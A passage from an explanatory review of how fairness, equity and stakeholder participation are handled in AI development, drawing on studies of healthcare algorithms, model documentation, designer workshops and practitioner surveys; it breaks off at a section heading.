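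Accountability may also have seemed premature, because none of the 44 systems was in routine clinical use. Even the 36% for equity is probably too high for hospital AI in general, since the review only included papers that mentioned ethics.

Discussing a value "in depth" is also a lower standard than operationalising it. A paper that presented a method for reducing bias met the standard, but so did one that only argued about bias at length. The WHO's guidance did not lead to broader discussion either, as publications covered an average of two principles in depth both before and after it came out.

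In *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, Wang, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies, published up to April 2022, that focused mainly on equity, diversity and inclusion in healthcare AI. Of the 20 that analysed data, all addressed these values in design and 19 in development, but only 2 in implementation, when a hospital or clinic puts a system to use. None mentioned them in connection with the team that built the system.

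The high figures for design and development mostly reflect work on bias. For instance, Coley and colleagues used the records of 1.4 million patients to compare how well models predicted suicide across racial and ethnic groups. Such comparisons are valuable for fairness, but researchers had mostly reduced inclusion to a question about data, as in many ethics guidelines.

The gap at implementation matters because a model with equal error rates can still have unequal effects. If a clinic follows up its high-risk patients by video call, those without a good internet connection may get less help. The gap concerning teams is harder to interpret because medical papers rarely describe their authors' backgrounds, so a diverse team might not have mentioned its diversity. All but one of the 20 studies used American patients, and the search ended before generative AI became common in healthcare.

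### Ethics in open-source model documentation

When developers release a model for others to build on, they often publish a model card, a short document that describes the model's intended uses, test results and limits. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) examined what developers write about ethics in these documents. They collected 2,347 model cards and introductory "README" files from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Hugging Face documents came from the 2,000 most downloaded models in December 2023.

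Gao and colleagues searched the documents for words such as "ethics", "fairness" and "accountability", used software to pick out related terms from the matching passages, and searched again with the longer list. Of the 2,347 documents, 977 matched, though some of those were false matches, such as a dataset described as "private" because its owners hadn't released it. Very few of the non-matching documents they sampled discussed ethics, so more than half of all the documents apparently didn't mention it. After removing irrelevant documents and near-identical passages, the team kept 265 for close reading.

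About half of the 265 documents described risks in the model's behavior, and 36% specifically mentioned biased output. Nearly half listed uses that the developers advised against or prohibited, such as making important decisions about people or generating disinformation. About 28% raised concerns about the training data, for example that it was mostly in English. Accountability was not a separate theme.

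Many of the warnings were too vague to act on. Of the mentions of biased output, 38% didn't specify the kind of bias, while 22% concerned gender, 10% race and less than 2% disability. A company building a hiring tool learns almost nothing from a warning that a model "may be biased". The developers of one model for detecting toxic comments provided much more useful information by publishing a table of its performance across ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Their documentation covers at least the measuring part of step 2, which a general warning doesn't go far enough to do because it covers only step 1.

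Developers also recommended precautions more often than they reported their own. Advice to later users appeared in 28% of the documents, and much of it was a general instruction to assess the risks. Only 17% described steps the developers had taken to reduce risk while building the model, and 5% described steps taken afterwards. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce similarly left ethical decisions to their customers. Developers have a reasonable excuse, since the creator of a general language model can't know that someone will use it to rank job applicants. But they could still publish the results of the tests they ran.

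Some developers may have done more than they wrote down, and others may have copied a warning without testing anything. The 265 documents also describe models from 2023 or earlier and are much shorter than the system cards that large AI companies now publish. Finding out whether a concern about fairness changed a model requires looking at its developers' decisions, starting with what they chose to have it predict.

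## Early design: a hospital risk algorithm and studies of concept selection

A well-known example of a harmful target variable comes from American healthcare. Many hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

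Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital risk algorithm's inputs, its predictions and data on what later happened to the patients. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

### How accurate predictions led to unequal care

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the manufacturer trained its algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

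Suppose two patients, Carol and Denise, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Carol lives near a clinic and sees several specialists, so her care cost $12,000 last year. Denise works shifts and lives two hours from the clinic by bus. She misses appointments, and her care cost $7,000. A model predicts that each woman's spending will stay the same and gives Carol the higher score, so she gets the last place in the programme. If their care does cost the same the next year, an engineer checking the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

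The real algorithm passed a similar check. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whichever group they belong to. If R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E means the average, the condition is:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The result depends on which outcome is compared. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly equal health care costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

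| Patients with similar risk scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

This is because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

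Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could in principle have corrected the problem. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Human review of an algorithm's output is therefore a weak safeguard if the algorithm has ranked people by the wrong measure.

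### Changing the target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data. The models all left out race and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
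| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected nearly twice the proportion of Black patients as the one trained on total cost, but it was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Whether that matters depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to help the sickest people, which is a question of values that can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

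The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

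The new target isn't perfect either. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so counting known conditions could still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The sickest patients also may not be the ones extra nursing would help most. And the study compared only Black and White patients, so it provides little evidence about other groups.

It is harder to establish how such tools have changed since. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to include better health measures in a future version, but there seems to be no public account of how many hospitals received one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper that revisits the case, still describes these algorithms as often designed to predict future spending. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an organisation that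 pays for healthcare reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. The manufacturer's experiment shows that a bad result could lead to a redesign, but it would reach step 4 of the five-step test only if the redesign replaced the version in use.

The decision to predict cost made the hospital algorithm unfair before it processed any patient records. More records would not have helped, because they would have shown the same lower spending on Black patients. Leaving out race did not help either, and predicting cost more accurately would have preserved the gap.

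Cost also looked like a reasonable technical choice. Insurers record costs carefully, and the programme aimed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a developer following normal practice would have made the same choice. A better target isn't always so easy to find, especially where experts disagree about what to look for, as they do over the signs of human trafficking.

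### "It is just a prototype"

Obermeyer and colleagues could see what the manufacturer had chosen, but not the discussions behind the choice. Interviews with developers give some idea of how such choices can go unexamined. For *This is Just a Prototype*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight people working on three healthcare projects in Finland. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a speech-based tool to help with diagnosis, and the third an indoor navigation tool. The projects resembled start-ups, with little time or money and a focus on prototypes, though they had real customers and tested the prototypes in practice.

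None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect people. The developers could think of possible harms when the interviewers asked, but these concerns had not changed their work. Several said responsibility was not yet an issue because they were only building a prototype. A member of the marginalisation project recognised that a mistake could affect how a region distributed its funds, but added that "no one is going to die because of it".

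The same teams documented their code, recorded who had changed it and tested it for errors, as software developers routinely do. This suggests that they weren't careless, and that they might have dealt with harm to patients if checking for it had been part of the same routine.

Vakkuri and colleagues chose healthcare because they expected developers there to pay more attention to ethics than developers elsewhere. But interviews with eight people in one country can't show how common the problem is, and these are partly out of date because they predate today's generative AI tools and the EU's AI Act. The interviews covered accountability, responsibility and transparency, but included no separate questions about fairness.

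### Choosing what to build

Teams may find it easier to act on ethical concerns while they are still comparing ideas. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 American professionals, including designers, data scientists, engineers and business strategists. In four teams, they pretended to be colleagues at an education company and assessed six AI product ideas in a 90-minute online workshop.

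Each idea came with a card listing who would pay for the product, who would use it, who else it would affect, what it would do and what data it needed. Participants first rated the idea on their own by answering 15 questions, including some about harm and biased data and others about revenue and running costs. Each team then placed the idea on a chart of risk and benefit.

All four teams judged two of the ideas high-risk and low-benefit. One was a system that would grade teachers, and a school district could use the grades to decide whom to lay off. The other would monitor students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teacher-grading system might have helped the administrators who would buy it, but participants decided that the risk to teachers mattered more. They generally preferred an AI careers adviser and a programming assistant, though they warned that the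 careers adviser could repeat gender and racial biases in past data.

Teams agreed on risks fairly quickly but argued more about benefits, often asking "benefits for whom?" The programming assistant, for example, might save a university money by taking paid tutoring work away from students. The same question would have been useful in the hospital case, because a team that had to say whether its algorithm was meant to help the hospital's budget or sick patients would have had more reason to question its use of cost.

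The workshop shows that professionals can weigh ethics and business together, but it doesn't show that they normally do. Jung and colleagues supplied the questions about harm, and the participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers also deliberately included some risky ideas, drawing on a database of past AI incidents, so some of the agreement may have been easy to reach. However, the recruitment materials didn't mention ethics, so the participants probably didn't have an unusual interest in it.

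In interviews after the workshop, most participants said they had no part in deciding what new products their employers made. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode them in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. People from start-ups described having to produce a first version within days, and dropping ideas that would take longer. Ethical risks usually came up at different stages of a project from financial and technical ones. A company could therefore give all its designers the cards and still build the teacher-grading system, because the designers would not be the ones deciding what to build. Users often have even less influence, since many companies consult them only once a design exists.

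### Whether designers can make values concrete

Designers who get a say may not know how to apply a value. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to invent an AI product that would help designers in three years' time. Each participant picked one value from a list of ten to guide the idea and could use tools such as ChatGPT.

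Most of the designers chose efficiency from the list. The paper suggests that AI tools had narrowed what they could imagine, because the tools easily produce ideas for saving time. The designers' own needs may also explain the choice, since they were inventing a product for people like themselves, and one said that efficiency appealed because of tight deadlines at work. The list included accountability and privacy but not fairness, equity or inclusion, so the study can't show how often designers would have chosen those.

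Sixteen of the 18 participants struggled to turn their chosen value into anything specific. One designer who wanted to support creativity couldn't say what that meant for the product's interface. ChatGPT's suggestions sometimes hid the difficulty. Another designer accepted a list of ideas that seemed to match the chosen value, and realised only later that there were many other possibilities. Participants were better at noticing potential harms than at describing what fulfilling a value would look like. A team that wants a fair product may therefore find it more useful to start by asking who the product could hurt than by asking how to make it fair.

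Participants worked alone with a single value in short sessions, whereas real teams have more time and must balance several values. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the tools from the difficulty of the task.

Some of the same researchers tried to make the task easier in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026). They created 24 cards about values and harms, a guide to what AI can do, and a chart for comparing values that conflict. Thirty designers watched videos about an early version and rated it, on average, 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many disliked having to score each value on a sliding scale, and one asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust. The researchers removed the scores, which may lead to better discussions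 but also means that an idea can't fail, so the toolkit on its own doesn't take a value to step 2.

Twelve other designers used the revised toolkit in 90-minute sessions. One had planned an app to detect stress in students and automatically suggest breaks. After placing the "autonomy" card beside another value, the designer realised that the app would take a choice away from students and restructured the idea.

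Designers who looked at cards about harm in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who looked later. This is only weak evidence that early reflection causes more change. The researchers did not assign when designers saw the cards, so the more reflective designers may have picked them up sooner. Designers who looked early also had more time left to revise. The toolkit doesn't cover the choice of datasets, and might not have led anyone to question medical spending as a measure of need.

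The toolkit paper also claims that studies "consistently show" that designers rarely make values explicit when thinking up AI products. It cites two works from 2024, a study by Li and colleagues of what user-experience designers think of generative AI and Nur Yildirim's doctoral thesis on discovering the right things to design with AI. Judging by their subjects, neither set out to measure how often teams discuss values. A study of designers' opinions could report many ethical worries without observing any meetings about new products. To support "rarely", researchers would need to observe such meetings at a range of companies and count how often values came up.

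The claim may still be true. The Finnish teams had not discussed effects on people, and the professionals in the concept-selection study said they didn't usually consider all the risks together. But these are the recollections of 23 people in two studies, which make the claim plausible but don't establish it.

### Whether ethics can come first

Some developers would object that nobody can specify ethical requirements before knowing what a system will do. Trial runs of the concept-selection exercise give this objection some support, since people struggled to judge vague ideas until they had details of what the system would do and whom it would affect. AI systems can also behave differently on new data, and users find purposes the designers never considered.

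The wrong early requirement can even do harm. If the hospital algorithm's developers had required from the outset that it predict cost equally well for Black and White patients, the algorithm would have met the requirement, and the company could have advertised it as fair.

The usual reply is that late changes are harder to make. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that prototypes influence the final product and that basic design decisions can be difficult to undo. Jung and colleagues cite research that found it often infeasible to fix ethical problems after training and release. This is plausible, but neither study compared how hard it is to make the same change early and late.

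The hospital case only partly supports the reply. Changing the target variable late was technically quite simple, since the manufacturer could keep the same data and training process and still remove most of the measured bias. But health systems were already using the algorithm on millions of patients. Much of the harm from the delay fell on sick people who missed out on extra care, and no company's estimate of the cost of a late change would include that harm.

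The objection is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Before collecting any data, a team can write down what it wants to know, what it will predict instead, and whom the difference might hurt. The developers of the hospital algorithm could have asked whether two equally ill patients would get the same score if one of them had trouble reaching a clinic. But they could only learn how doctors would respond to the scores once the tool was in use.

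Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine AI practitioners and found that vague policies and fast development cycles weakened their initial intentions to design responsibly. A team that first decides to predict illness rather than cost could switch to cost months later because the cost data are easier to get. The team is more likely to keep its original choice if it records that choice as a requirement and someone has the authority to refuse the switch.

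## Inclusion: who is consulted in commercial AI projects

Software companies have consulted people outside their development teams for decades. Agile development, the industry's most common method, relies on regular contact with customers, and in user-centred design potential users try a product during development. Ethics guidance goes further, recommending that developers consult people who may never buy or operate a system but are affected by its results, such as the applicants a hiring tool ranks.

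Stakeholder involvement means consulting people who use, build or are affected by a system, or sharing decisions with them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined whether stakeholder involvement as usually practised in commercial projects achieves the aims set out in guidance. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, and interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each. Most survey questions concerned one system the respondent had worked on, so the answers describe actual projects, not just intentions.

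### What the guidance expects

The 29 organisations included the OECD, the WHO, Amnesty International and the European Commission. Kallina and colleagues left out companies' own guidance because they wanted to compare outside expectations with commercial practice. They grouped the organisations' reasons for recommending involvement into five benefits. The right-hand column applies each benefit to the hiring tool.

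| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the power to decide | 26 | Job seekers help settle whether and how software should rank applicants |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Carers explain why their employment histories have gaps |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Blind applicants point out that they can't complete the form |
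| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Applicants learn what the ranking can and can't measure |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Outside groups check the results after release |

The researchers compiled the list of organisations from earlier surveys of the field, their own knowledge and experts' suggestions, so the figure of 26 out of 29 can't be generalised to all bodies that publish AI guidance. In this sample, sharing power was as common a reason as gathering information. The difference matters because a company can ignore what a panel of job seekers tells it, whereas rebalancing power requires the company to give some up.

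### Whom companies consult, and why

Practitioners mostly gave other reasons. They most often selected understanding stakeholders' needs (58%), understanding their concerns (52%) and making the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% said they wanted to give agency to the people the system affects. Meeting legal requirements was a reason for 28%, who ranked it among their most important.

Nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to make sure that a client got what it wanted or that a product would find a market, although "understanding needs" could cover anyone's needs.

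Typical end users took part in 58% of projects, and outside experts in the relevant field took part in 23%. Although 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved them. This group includes rejected job applicants. It also includes survivors of human trafficking, who are often left out of the design of systems meant to help them.

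These percentages cover all 130 respondents, so they don't show whether the few projects that involved the public were the ones that affected it. The table below separates projects that affected the public from those that didn't, using counts calculated from Kallina and colleagues' published percentages.

| Group | Involved when the practitioner expected an effect on the group | Involved when the practitioner did not |
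|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

None of the three differences is statistically significant. Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement was independent of whether a system affected a group, but the tests can't establish that. Only five practitioners in the whole survey had involved the public. Those who expected their system to affect the public had involved it at nearly four times the rate of the others, and with so few cases a test could easily miss a real difference. The evidence that involvement was low is much stronger, since 34 of the 37 practitioners who expected their system to affect the public had not involved it.

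Regulation seems to bring lawyers into AI projects more reliably than it brings in the people the rules protect. In regulated industries, 59% of practitioners had involved their company's legal team, compared with 29% in other industries, a statistically significant difference. Practitioners in regulated industries had also involved affected non-users more often (17% compared with 5%), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

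### Consultation after the main decisions

Most outside involvement came late in development. The two most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), both of which require something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said they mostly consulted outsiders in the later stages. None described setting a system's objective together with its users or the people it would affect. In nearly every case, their own management or a customer's management had set the objective. Three interviewees did consult outsiders to check whether the objective was worth pursuing.

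This timing limits what consultation can change. If the makers of the hospital risk algorithm had tested a prototype with nurses, they might have learned that the score was hard to find on the screen. But they would already have chosen to predict cost, and a nurse asked about the layout would have had little reason to question that choice.

Companies appear to consult users more than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2022 contained little evidence that companies involved end users in responsible AI work. Since 2023, a growing number have described users helping to test and audit systems, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. However, users are still usually involved after the team has settled the core features, and their feedback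 often reaches developers second-hand through user-experience researchers. The increase is mostly in users finding faults, and has not given them much say in what a company builds.

### Conflicts inside the company

Eight of the ten interviewees in Kallina and colleagues' study said that findings from consultation could conflict with commercial interests. Seven said they could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed the system should do. As one put it, "people are managing egos and careers." A manager who has promoted a product therefore has a reason to avoid consulting people about whether they need it.

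A technical worker at a software company with more than 10,000 employees had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said management was interested only in the damage to the company's reputation and would "do a bit" if bad press threatened its numbers. The worker also described pressure to get findings that matched management's goals. Several of the study's most striking quotations come from this single account, but nearly half of the interviewees said the main difficulty was getting their companies to act on what they had learned from stakeholders.

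Most interviewees saw themselves as mediators who argued for outsiders' interests within limits set by the business. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study of people who are affected by AI systems but don't use them, similarly describes practitioners as brokers trying to create meaningful participation. Brokers often lack the authority to grant the requests they pass on. When Kallina and colleagues asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% of practitioners named the developer team and 35% named senior executives. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named user-experience researchers, who are usually the people trained to run such consultations.

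Even a company with no such conflicts would face obstacles. Deng and colleagues found that domain experts are expensive and often unavailable when a team needs them. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data, and executives are reluctant to show unreleased features to outsiders. A team that wanted to consult disabled job seekers before designing its hiring tool might lack the budget to pay them, a lawful list of people to invite, and permission to tell them what the product was.

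### How far the survey can be trusted

Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected people with experience in areas such as coding or interface design and then asked about their AI work. They ended the survey for anyone who reported none, but relied on people's own descriptions of their jobs. A quarter of respondents had worked on AI for less than a year. A junior programmer may not know that another department interviewed affected people before the project began, so the survey could understate early involvement.

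Other features of the sample probably raise the figures. The recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, which would tend to attract people who care about it. The ten interviewees were an even more select group, drawn from respondents who had volunteered an email address for further research. Nine were men, six lived in the United Kingdom, and one worked in the public sector. The eight interviewees who reported commercial conflicts are therefore good evidence that such conflicts occur in a range of companies, but not that 80% of AI companies have them.

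The survey sample was also 82% male and 84% European, so its exact percentages may not hold for American or Asian companies. The broad contrast is more secure, because the share of respondents whose systems affected the public (28%) was seven times the share who involved the public (4%). Kallina and colleagues also cite earlier interviews by Groves and colleagues with practitioners chosen for their positive attitude to involvement. Even these practitioners rarely reported any public participation at work, and they often blamed a lack of time and money.

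### What commercial consultation achieves

Consulting users for commercial reasons still does some good. Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in clinics, which traced most problems after installation to a poor fit with clinicians' needs and routines. A diagnostic tool that doctors can't fit into an appointment won't help patients, however fair its predictions. Talking to doctors early could prevent that, and the company would profit too. Consulting lawyers and outside experts can also stop a team from releasing something illegal. One interviewee's team had asked experts for "their professional OK" because it didn't want to break the law.

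Kallina and colleagues accept part of this argument. They rated current practice's contribution to understanding a system's setting and anticipating risks as medium, though only for the groups that companies consult. They rated its contribution to public scrutiny as low, and to sharing power and building public trust as very low. These ratings are the researchers' own estimates, but they follow fairly directly from the survey.

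The benefits also go mainly to the people the company consults. Recruiters who test a hiring tool might request a shorter list and a button that hides applicants with career gaps. Both changes would make the product easier to use and sell, but the second would hurt a carer who left work for four years, and nobody in the test would have a reason to mention her.

### Participation without power

The usual way to compare levels of participation is the ladder Sherry Arnstein described in 1969 in her work on American city planning. On the lower rungs, officials inform or consult citizens but keep the decision, while on the upper rungs citizens share the decision or control it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adapts the ladder to AI and stresses that it measures how power is distributed, not how many people attend. A panel of eight that could veto a product would be near the top, while a company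 that surveyed 10,000 job seekers could still be on a low rung.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement makes a system look more legitimate than it is. They distinguished three forms of participation:

- Participation as work covers people whose data or labour improves a system, sometimes without their consent or any payment.
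- Participation as consultation includes one-off exercises such as focus groups.
- Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship in which, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains it, communities help determine whether anyone should build the model at all.

By this standard, the prototype tests in Kallina and colleagues' survey are at most consultation. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes research that found most academic projects also go no further than consultation.

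Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep the final decision. Participants may disagree with each other or fail to represent the wider group, and the company, not the panel, will be liable if the product breaks the law. Participants without a veto can still have an effect if they give a sympathetic manager or a regulator evidence to use. The objection to consultation without a veto is strongest when a company advertises the consultation but has already ruled out any change that would cost it money.

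*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes counting participation only where a record links someone's contribution to a change in the system or its governance. This resembles step 4 of the five-step test, and it would exclude a workshop whose notes nobody read. However, a company could still appear inclusive if it adopted ten suggestions about minor details, such as the colour of a button, and rejected the only one about the system's objective. A useful record would therefore also include the requests that the company turned down and its reasons.

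Some AI projects involve people earlier and give them more influence. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 projects in which affected people or front-line workers had a documented way to influence decisions. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, but took part in model development in only nine. The map excludes user testing that had no influence over decisions and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, so it can't show how common such participation is. It does show that outsiders can help choose an objective before a system exists. Public bodies have also consulted affected people about particular models, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients.

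### Tenants who stopped a facial recognition system

Some people have changed a project without an invitation from its developers. The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, two apartment buildings in Brooklyn with 718 homes, planned to install facial recognition at the entrances. In May 2019, over 130 tenants filed a legal objection (Legal Services NYC, *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application*, 2019). They disputed the landlord's claim that their biometric data was no different from a photograph, and objected to the control the system would give him over that data.

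The tenants also raised concerns about fairness. Icemae Downes, who had lived there for more than 50 years, said the technology "does not really accurately scan women of color's faces". Most residents were women of colour, so such errors could have locked many of them out of their homes. A prototype test might have revealed those errors, but making the system more accurate would not have addressed the objection to collecting the data.

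The tenants had an unusual advantage because their apartments were rent-regulated. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019) explains that landlords of such buildings had to apply to a state housing agency before modifying a service. The tenants could therefore formally object before the system was installed, and the agency could refuse permission. The agency had never handled an application for facial recognition. That November the landlord dropped the plan, according to The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019). The objection had also attracted press coverage, so it is hard to say how much the legal process alone contributed.

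The victory covered one site, and the tenants had no say in how the supplier designed its product for other buildings. They also depended on a rent regulation rule that had nothing to do with AI. No agency would have had to consider the same arguments from tenants in an unregulated building.

An AI system is often harder to stop once it is running. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. Four challenges succeeded within a year, and in all four the harm was immediate, the institution responsible was obvious, and it had a cheap alternative. In São Paulo, the metro kept its facial recognition cameras despite organised opposition, as the authorities cited public safety and argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases, so their study can't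 show how often challenges succeed, but it suggests why the Brooklyn tenants benefited from objecting before the landlord had installed anything.

People can also have influence because an organisation needs their work. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports that the foundation paused the trial after an overwhelmingly negative response from Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Some had complained that they had been told too little beforehand, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*, and the foundation said it would return to the idea. Rejected job applicants have no comparable leverage, since a hiring company loses nothing if they refuse to cooperate.

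Even a successful challenge to an algorithm may not last. In 2018, Missouri published a proposed algorithm for deciding who could receive care at home. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* recounts that advocates tested it using information from people already in the programme and found that 66% would lose their eligibility. The state paused the plan in 2021. But in October 2024, the Missouri radio station KBIA (2024) reported on a new algorithm that legal advocates expected to cut off people who needed care, including a 70-year-old woman who had had a stroke and received 40 hours of help a week.

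## Development teams: what practitioners know, do and are able to change

Developers may not see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who do may lack the authority to act on it. Between February and April 2021, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 people at Australia's national science agency who worked on subjects such as genetics, patient records, threatened species and drones. Twelve led a team or group, so most of the 21 probably had some say in how their projects ran.

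### Fairness and accountability at a research agency

The participants who discussed fairness talked mostly about data. One who worked on genetics described how hard it is to stop a model from learning mainly about the largest group. Developers can discard some of that group's records, but the participant called this "a very crude approach" because those records may contain a subtle variation that the model needs. Developers can instead keep every record and give smaller groups more weight, but someone has to guess the right weights.

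Another participant suggested removing identifying information. This is a weak safeguard on its own, since the American hospital algorithm did not use race and still disadvantaged Black patients.

One participant thought leaving groups out could be justified. For example, a medical study might begin with a single ethnic group, because less variation makes a pattern easier to find, and check only later whether the pattern holds for others. The same participant said a model for loan applications had to treat every group the same. This distinction is reasonable as long as someone does the later check.

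Accountability came up in 13 of the interviews. Participants mostly associated it with explaining a model's output, testing the model on new data, keeping logs and publishing results that others could reproduce. All of these would help an investigator, but Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that whoever is being held accountable may face consequences.

The participants disagreed about who should answer for a system's results. One said that the creator of a technology is as responsible as the people who decide how to use it. Another, much like the Finnish developers who were "only" building prototypes, thought this didn't apply to projects still in research and development. A third said that whether a system worked in ten years was "not under our control".

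Developers often lose control of what they build. One participant's team agreed with a client on the criteria for a system's recommendations, but the client then ignored the recommendations and used other criteria. Developers can still answer for what they did control, such as which groups they tested the system on.

A project with Indigenous communities came closer to Bovens's definition of accountability. The communities helped create the system and told the team that "we have to benefit from the process, not just the outcome", so the team also had to help them build digital skills. Sanderson and colleagues don't say what the communities could have done if the team had failed.

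### Risks assessed once and then forgotten

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analysed the same interviews and concluded that ethical risk assessment was often "done-once-and-forget", meaning that teams assessed the risks at one point in development and didn't return to them. This is a problem because some systems keep learning after release, and even a fixed model can go out of date as the world changes. One participant pointed out that a model built on ten-year-old data doesn't reflect people's current risk of disease.

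The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the phrase suggests. Lu and colleagues illustrate it with one participant's privacy assessment and don't count how many projects followed the same pattern. That assessment did lead the team to add privacy controls and let people mark information they didn't want others to see. It therefore changed the system (step 4 of the five-step test), but there seems to have been no check after release (step 5).

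Other values often didn't even reach step 2. Lu and colleagues found that teams either left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. For example, a project leader might tell a team that its forecasts of grass yields will help the environment. One participant said "you do feel good" about such work, but the team can't judge from that feeling whether the forecasts have helped.

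Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* that teams typically considered each risk in isolation. When two principles conflicted, teams often chose one without bringing together the people affected to weigh both.

All three papers draw on the same 21 interviews, so their agreement doesn't strengthen the findings. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) provides some independent support. It combined seven interviews with a survey of 51 practitioners and also found that teams had failed to build ethical decisions into the development lifecycle.

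### What 414 practitioners reported

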